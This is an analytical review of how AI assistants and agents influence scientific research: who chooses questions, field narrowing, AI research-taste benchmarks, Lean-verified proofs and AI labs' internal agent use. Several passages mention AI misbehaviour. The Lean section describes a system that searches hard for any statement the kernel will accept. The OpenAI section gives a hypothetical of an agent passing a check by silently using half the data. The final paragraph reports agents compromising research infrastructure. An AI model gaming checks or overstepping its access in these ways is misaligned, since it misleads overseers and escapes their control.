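Labeling each message a scientist sends to an AI assistant shows what the scientist asked for, but who chose the research direction depends on what the scientist did with the replies. A biologist might ask for five research directions, pick the second, and send ten more messages to refine it. Only one of the eleven messages asks for a proposal, so a count of the labels could record the biologist as supplying the idea 91% of the time, although the assistant came up with it. A chemist might instead ask for proposals twenty times, reject them all, and pursue a question that a colleague raised. The count could then credit the assistant with the idea, although it came from the colleague.

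Decisions the assistant makes by default are even harder to find, because nobody asks for them. If a scientist requests a plot and the assistant drops three outlying measurements to draw it, the count shows only one more request for data analysis. Even someone who found the decision in the code would have to ask whether the scientist had noticed it.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines decisions more directly. Anthropic used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The users came from many occupations, so the percentages may differ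 for scientists.

This division of labour resembles the one described in the first claim, although Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. In research, however, an execution decision can also be essential, like the choice of datasets in the shape puzzle. A user who approves Claude's plan after comparing it with two others may also type the same few words as one who has barely read it.

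Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts, who are best placed to spot a bad decision, therefore had about five times as much text to check per instruction. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. Decisions are probably made by default more often in those sessions, because no person is there to consider them.

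### Companies studying their own customers

All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. Torres (2026) observed in September, in *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that each now sold products aimed at scientists. OpenAI employs two of the three people who wrote its study and pays the third as a contractor. It announced the results on 16 November, the same day its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered free access to up to 200,000 researchers.

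The time savings deserve more scepticism than the other findings, because large savings help the companies sell subscriptions and the figures are users' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The companies had less reason to exaggerate the burden of checking, the backlog of hypotheses or the tilt towards safer questions that Google's respondents reported. Those findings deserve more trust, even though they are also self-reported.

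A company can also present an accurate figure in a flattering way. OpenAI's summary page has the heading "Scientists stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". An equally accurate heading would be "Scientists do not follow up on about two-thirds of their requests".

Outsiders have begun to get access to such records. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's system to analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic released the aggregate data. Ai2, which makes a research assistant called Asta, published a dataset of 258,935 queries and 432,059 records of what users clicked.

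Unlike message counts, clicks can show whether people just take the first option on a list. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) reports that researchers move through results out of order, which suggests they look around before settling on one. But choosing what to read next is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study, because a bad choice wastes a few minutes instead of a year.

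## Which questions a field asks once its scientists adopt AI

A scientist who picks a question because it suits an AI tool may have thought hard about the choice. But if thousands of scientists do the same, their field may concentrate on a few kinds of problem without anyone having decided that it should. Researchers can detect this pattern in the papers that whole fields publish, but not in surveys of individual scientists.

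The largest study of such papers is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of just using them.

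### How much ground AI papers cover

To find the papers that used AI, the team trained two copies of BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text. They trained one on titles and the other on abstracts, then averaged the outputs. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications, with three experts labelling each paper. The model scored 0.875 against the experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

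This method detects AI use only when a paper's title or abstract mentions it. It counts a chemist who trains a neural network to predict reactions as an adopter, but not one who asks ChatGPT for ideas without mentioning it there. "Adopting AI" here therefore mostly means using it as a scientific instrument.

To measure breadth, the team used a second model that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar topics close together. The "knowledge extent" of a set of papers is the distance from the set's centre to its farthest paper:

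knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the papers in the set. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, compared the extents of the two sets, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Because the extent is a maximum, one outlying paper can change it, but AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics, which a single outlier would not explain.

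The team also measured engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. For example, ten papers that cite one study form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower when the earlier work was an AI paper, which in this example would mean about seven pairs instead of nine. Some of the papers that did not cite each other were on nearly identical topics, so researchers may have duplicated work without knowing it.

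Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years sooner, so they began choosing research questions earlier in their careers.

The 4.63% figure is a comparison between AI papers and other papers, so it does not show that any field became narrower after its scientists adopted AI. A field could gain a cluster of AI papers without losing any of its other research, especially when the AI papers make up less than 1% of its output. To show that AI narrows a field, someone would have to find that scientists had dropped other questions for ones that suit AI.

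*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable pattern, in which research that used AI tended to score higher on both novelty and citations, though this depended heavily on how scientists used it. Both studies can be right, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group cluster in the same area.

### Why AI papers cluster

Hao and colleagues think that scientists who use AI gravitate towards problems with plenty of data. A neural network needs many examples to learn from, so a biologist who wants to use one has a reason to study proteins with thousands of known structures instead of the origin of life. The team roughly estimated how much data each topic had by counting words such as "dataset" in the titles and abstracts of its papers. Topics with more of these words had a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation was 0.24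 up to 2014, 0.36 in 2015–2022 and 0.43 from 2023. A topic's earlier citations, earlier novelty and funding had almost no correlation with AI use.

Data cannot be the whole explanation, however. When the team sorted topics into ten tiers by each of these factors, AI papers still covered a narrower range within every tier. Some of the gap may exist because any technique suits some problems better than others. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, would probably also cover a narrower range than papers in general. AI papers also describe similar methods in their abstracts, which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

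Scientists who adopt AI may already differ from those who don't. Hao and colleagues tested this for careers by matching 11,019 scientists who adopted AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar citation records up to then but never adopted it. By their tenth year, the adopters received 24% more citations a year than their matches. A similar comparison of output found that adopters published about 10% more. These gaps are far smaller than those found without matching, which suggests that much of AI's apparent advantage comes from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who don't. Matching on past citations also doesn't account for ambition, equipment or choice of topic. The test measured career success rather than breadth of topics, so it doesn't rule out that scientists who already preferred crowded, data-rich topics were quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge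 that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Nearly all of this happened before research agents. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers, about 12%, date from 2023 or later, and the most common AI methods over the whole period include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades old. The team found the same patterns in the recent papers but called that analysis preliminary. Agents might make questions with little data easier to study, or they might make those with plenty of data even easier to study.

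It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range of topics does. Across 252 subfields, breadth had almost no correlation with how often papers were cited or how far they displaced earlier work. Hao and colleagues conclude that breadth does not harm a subfield, but the same result provides no evidence that narrow subfields do worse.

### When scientists work within the AI's reach

Scientists might also change their questions because of how other people use AI. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model in which every question is a point on a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, and uncertainty grows with distance from questions already answered. Decision-makers, such as doctors choosing a dose, rely on an estimate only when its variance is no greater than a set limit. A scientist's reward equals the value of the discovery to these decision-makers.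 Research costs more the farther scientists go from existing knowledge and the surer they want to be of success.

The AI in the model helps decision-makers but does not make research easier. If two answered questions are no more than a certain distance apart, called the AI's range, it answers every question between them perfectly. It cannot help with any other question. For example, it might work out the effect of a 30 mg dose from trials at 10 mg and 50 mg, but it could not predict the effect of 100 mg.

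Without AI, a discovery at distance d beyond the frontier is worth

d − d²/6q

The first term is the new ground the discovery opens up, and the second is the loss from uncertainty about the questions in between. If d is within the AI's range, the uncertainty disappears and the discovery is worth the full d. The table shows what a scientist would do if q were 10 and research cost almost nothing.

| AI's range | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the discovery |
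|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without the AI, the scientist would aim for a discovery at a distance of 30. If the AI's range is 10, working within it would be worth only 10, so the scientist ignores the AI. If the range is 20, a discovery at 20 is worth more than one at 30, so the scientist becomes less ambitious. Ambition rises only when the range exceeds 30. Gans says that the dip in ambition occurs only if research is cheap enough, but the model's equations imply that it occurs whatever research costs. If the range ends just short of the scientist's original target, stopping there gives up almost no distance and removes all the uncertainty.

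Once the AI is good enough to be worth using, knowledge grows in what Gans calls "stepping stones". Each scientist makes the next discovery exactly one AI range beyond the last, so with a range of 20, discoveries fall at distances of 20, 40, 60 and so on from the first answered question. Scientists have no reason to go back and study the gaps, because the AI already fills them.

Gans argues that a less ambitious scientist may still do more good, since doctors and other decision-makers get better answers. But over a range of AI ability in the model, scientists hold back when a planner who cared about future research would still want them to go farther. The planner and the scientists agree only once the AI is more capable.

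Gans's model is not based on data, and the clustering that Hao and colleagues found doesn't test it, because they measured how widely papers spread rather than how far each one went beyond existing knowledge. The model does show that a shift towards AI-friendly questions need not mean that scientists have stopped thinking. The scientist in the model compares every option before choosing to work within the AI's reach. A real scientist might do the same, or might start with whichever dataset is easiest to load into the software, and the published papers would look alike in either case.

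### Could AI choose the questions?

Gans assumed that AI could not extend knowledge beyond what people had already found. By November 2026, AI was solving hard open problems in mathematics, and the political scientists Hall and Myers wondered how soon AI agents would also set their own research agendas. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), they compared AI's proposals with the work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser.

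Their test, SnyderBench, covered 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Given summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, each model made 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. This produced more than 260 usable proposals. Graders saw an AI proposal beside a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

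GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design only 9% of the time. Models improved abruptly in January 2026, when they began to look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design.

The questions were much weaker. No model from before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and no OpenAI model did either. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some of the company's cheaper models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

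The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because it set all their usable attempts against papers that had already proved influential. But its standard for research design may have been too low, since many of Snyder's papers are decades old and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect.

A more basic problem with the scores for questions is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be fixed, and that people may value some questions partly because a person asked them. But random disagreement alone would not explain the low scores, since it would push every model's win rate towards 50%.

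Experts in AI safety have similar trouble agreeing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. When one pair of researchers preferred one proposal to another, a second pair agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements and the team kept only the researchers' strong preferences. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

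The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart. Researchers agreed about these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and most models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The test also leaves out pairs with similar scores, where a laboratory would most need good judgement.

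### Measurements that seem to disagree

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) appears to show that AI already has better research taste than people. Models tried to improve results on eight AI research problems by choosing which experiments to run. A separate coding agent ran every experiment for both the models and the 24 human experts, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Both groups worked under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

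The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more slowly and without accelerating.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem and the measure of success in advance, and chose tasks with quick feedback. Their test covers choosing experiments, which the newest models also did well on SnyderBench. It does not show whether a model would have chosen a problem worth working on.

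This conflicts with *IdeaTaste*, in which Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found models weaker on approaches than on directions. The researchers gave six models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The ideas in the proposals matched those papers only 18% as closely as the papers matched one another. The models often proposed problems that people went on to study, but rarely the concrete approaches or research plans.

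Part of the explanation is that the two tests define success differently. A SnyderBench design succeeds if it would answer its question, while an IdeaTaste approach succeeds if people in the field also used it. A sound but unusual plan would therefore do well on SnyderBench and badly on IdeaTaste. The models also differed, since IdeaTaste included small, cheap ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

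Judging AI proposals by whether they match what a field did next is also questionable, because the field may have missed something better. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities.

### If everyone asks the same models

Even good suggestions could narrow a field if every laboratory received the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers.

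That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. In their own sample, about 80% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and the requests were not about research.

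IdeaTaste compares AI models' research ideas with people's. Its diversity score is roughly the share of ideas in a proposal that don't appear in similar proposals from the same group. For research on machine learning systems, people's published papers scored 85%. The table shows how two of the models scored with different inputs from the researchers.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Scout |
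|---|---|---|
| Only a description of the research area | 17% | 35% |
| A list of the area's most common topics | 15% | 33% |
| An assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | 53% | 72% |

Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so the sameness comes partly from how people ask. But in IdeaTaste, a list of topics made no real difference. The models' ideas became much more varied only when the researchers also assigned each agent a topic.

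## Mathematics: what is left to decide when a computer checks the proof

Automation should free people's attention most easily in mathematics, because a computer can check proofs as well as produce them. In other sciences, someone who hands an analysis to an agent still has to check it for errors, whereas a mathematician can ask for a proof in a form that a program can verify line by line.

### How a proof assistant works

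A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts beginners on the theorem that 2 = 2. A user can type "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof and carry on, but Lean will list the gap among the theorem's assumptions. Lean sends a finished proof to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms or theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

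Most proofs build on earlier results, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The work of translating proofs into a language like Lean used to put most mathematicians off. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

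A proof that Lean accepts still needs some scrutiny, especially if AI wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recommends asking four questions. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does all the code compile without errors? Does it prove that statement and no other? Is the proof valid? Computers can settle the last three, though this sometimes takes a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he wouldn't vouch for anything until the company lent him a bigger one. The first question needs a person who can read both the mathematics and Lean.

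### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. It is enough to show that for every number N there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. An invented but plausible attempt to write this in Lean is:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

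In words, for every N there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Lean would accept a very short proof that chooses p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, and in logic an "if … then" claim is true whenever its first half is false. The proof is valid but has nothing to do with twin primes, because the formula has an arrow where it should have the symbol for "and".

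A slip can also make the formal statement false. Buzzard's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake does little harm, since nobody can complete the proof. The twin prime mistake is more dangerous, particularly with an AI system that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept.

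A one-line statement is quick to read, but its terms depend on definitions elsewhere. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet have. Somebody would have to read them all to be sure what the statement meant.

People can also assume that a check covers more than it does. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. But a reader who saw the code and assumed it checked the main theorem would be relying on a check that nobody had run,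 much as Parasuraman's participants relied on a monitor that was missing faults.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Under the hypothesis, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude.

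Claude had already tried the problem that year. Anthropic reported in August that a staff member had simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum proportion of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Alpöge gave much more direction. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the analogous situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

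His example is a single suggestion Claude made about adapting an argument that Sergei Stepanov found decades ago. Stepanov's argument is for a counterpart of the hypothesis in which functions replace whole numbers. It uses multiplicity, which is how many times over a function is zero at a point (x² is zero twice over at 0). Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude tried a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate one more degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand.

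By his own account, Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, while Claude proposed at least one of the decisive ideas and did much of the technical work. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. His account is also modest, since he acknowledges releasing a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. According to a timeline that Claude compiled, the work took about six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

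### Twenty lines to read

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, using Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. This variety matters because a bug had been found in Lean's kernel earlier in the year. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

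Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports his own checks of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He found that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that neither Lean's kernel nor an independent one found errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that it passed too. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT both used Claude Code to help run their checks of the original proof; Sutherland's results are in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verdict came from fixed programs rather than from Claude, so Claude's role in checking its own proof is not a worry here. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could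 rerun them.

That left people with about twenty lines to read, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the main statement, which was not Alpöge's or Claude's, twenty months before anybody had a proof, and it had already needed a correction. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version gets an arbitrary one there. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that Loeffler's first statement of the hypothesis did not exclude that point. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.977, so the missing clause would have done no harm, but somebody had to think of checking.

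Alpöge's release also proved the hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The three statements about these were new, so they needed a fresh reading. In two of them, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would include zeros off the line and make the statement false.

Reading the twenty lines establishes what the proof proves, but not why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proves. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

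Mathematicians differ over how much this matters. Hales cares most about reliability, which a computer check provides. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, wants more than reliability. After Alpöge solved it with Claude in July, Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### An error from 1986

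Checking can also direct attention to where it is needed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages, so hardly anyone could have checked the whole argument. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. People chose which published proof to follow and gave the agents a blueprint of it.

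The agents found many errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious, about one for every 440 pages. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, which names a counterexample, a key claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false. The theorem still holds, because Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and proved a new result that made a different argument possible.

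This is good evidence for the claim that automation frees attention. Specialists had relied on the 1986 argument for forty years. No referee can read all 15,000 pages with equal care, but a kernel checks every step the same way. The experts could then spend their time on a gap they had not known about.

The formal statement has had much less scrutiny than the proof. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no family. These belong to a library called Tau Ceti. According to Lean's website, people set the library's direction while AI writes and reviews the code. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real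 group off the list and make the theorem false. But the people relying on the statement are inferring from the proof's success that the definitions are right, instead of reading them.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

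### Authors who cannot explain their papers

A mathematician who no longer has to find or check a proof could spend more time on what it means, or write another paper. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are preparing for the second possibility. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying the problem. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their results.

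The committee therefore adopted experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and no longer anonymous. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it if the authors consent. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

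The last rule directly tests whether an author has paid attention, but not whether reviewers have, since they don't have to watch the videos. At the minimum length, videos for all 1,665 papers on STOC's public list would run to 555 hours. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. With 99 members, it now has about 17 papers per member, compared with eight if there had been 800 submissions. Unless members spend twice as long reviewing, or AI does part of the reviewing, each decision will get about half as much attention.

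The rise does not show how many authors failed to understand their papers, and the committee gives no figure. Some may have used the time they saved to understand more problems. But the committee evidently no longer treats a correct proof as a sign that its author understands it. A correct proof was a fairly good sign of understanding for most of the history of mathematics, because finding one usually required it.

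A hiring committee that counts papers would face the same difficulty. If it instead considered only three of each candidate's recent papers and tested how well the candidate understood them, a candidate with twenty would have no advantage in numbers over one with three. Candidates with many papers would also have more reason to spend time on their best ones.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

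When the research system Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on its list, the choice affected what its study could find. Claude must have made many choices in 17 million lines of Lean, but none of them could change what the theorem states, so people only had to read the statement and the definitions behind it. In most sciences, the choices that determine what a result means are scattered through the work instead of being confined to one part. Alignment research also has no comparable checker for whether a model is safe.

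A faulty proof also fails obviously, as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to do. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects it, whether or not anybody is watching. That removes much of the danger of complacency, but only for errors in the proof.

Another advantage of the Riemann hypothesis was that mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that it mattered. They had worked out many of its consequences and, by 2025, had written it in Lean. Alpöge could work on the question, and others could read the answer, without first having to decide whether the problem was important. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release do not have that history. Lean can check each of them separately, but mathematicians have to decide which ones deserve the months of work that Rubinstein and others are now putting into the Riemann result.

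## What AI laboratories report about their own researchers

Researchers at AI companies are giving a growing share of their work to agents, although they have nothing like Lean's kernel to check most of what they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on this. These describe agents working on real projects with users who know the technology well, so they bear on the question more directly than records of what customers type. But the companies are describing themselves, and they use their own models for much of the measurement.

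### More agent hours than human hours

In August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, OpenAI says, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI's second report, *The jagged frontier*, published in November, gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day for each researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in August.

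An average of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours. A researcher who spent the whole workday following the agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of the agents' work. However, running time is a poor guide to how many decisions agents make. An agent that monitors a training run overnight may make hardly any, and monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew most between January and August.

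Use also varies widely around these averages. In August, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over eleven times the median. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the heaviest users may not be the people who choose what to study.

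The Rundown AI reports that at the busiest point of an average day, over two thirds of researchers have four or more agents working in parallel. OpenAI's September report counted subagents, which are agents that other agents start, so a researcher with four agents may have started only one and be following only that one. Following one agent is less distracting than following four, so these researchers may not have the divided attention that made Parasuraman's participants miss faults. But they then learn what the other three agents decided only if the first agent passes it on.

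### How OpenAI decides whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI measures success with what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that judges how each delegated task turned out. The company groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It then drops any task whose outcome is uncertain, and any point on the graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Dropping the uncertain cases probably removes many of the tasks that matter most here. A log will usually show whether a crashed job now runs, but it may not show whether an agent interpreted an experiment correctly. The success rate therefore probably describes mainly tasks whose outcomes are easy to verify. It could also count some default decisions as successes. If a researcher asks for a model that trains without crashing, and the agent achieves this by using half of the data, the classifier might record a success.

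On this measure, agents have improved quickly. In March, without anyone stepping in, they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

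This variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks also changed. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If one task in five is monitoring, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more monitoring, so that it makes up two tasks in five, the rate rises to 47%, though the agents have not improved. Grouping tasks by length does not solve this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

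The success rate could also be biased the other way. It would understate how much the agents have improved if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Either way, somebody has to judge which tasks to delegate, and the success rate doesn't show whether the agents have improved or people have become better at choosing tasks for them.

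### Does less planning by agents mean more planning by people?

High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. People plausibly do the planning, but this figure is weak evidence that they do, and it is no evidence that they have more time for planning now that agents write the code.

The amount of text is a poor measure of planning because plans are short. If an agent writes a 300-word plan for a study and then 60,000 words of code and notes to carry it out, planning is only 0.5% of its text, even though the agent planned the entire study. OpenAI's tally would also count many essential decisions as code or analysis. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, so agents were probably producing more planning text than before, even if its share stayed small.

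The figure also doesn't cover what people do. Even if agents did no planning, researchers might plan less than they used to. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. If researchers run twice as many experiments but spend no more time planning, each experiment gets half as much planning, although people still do all of it.

OpenAI says that people still choose its priorities and which ideas are worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. For example, on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment.

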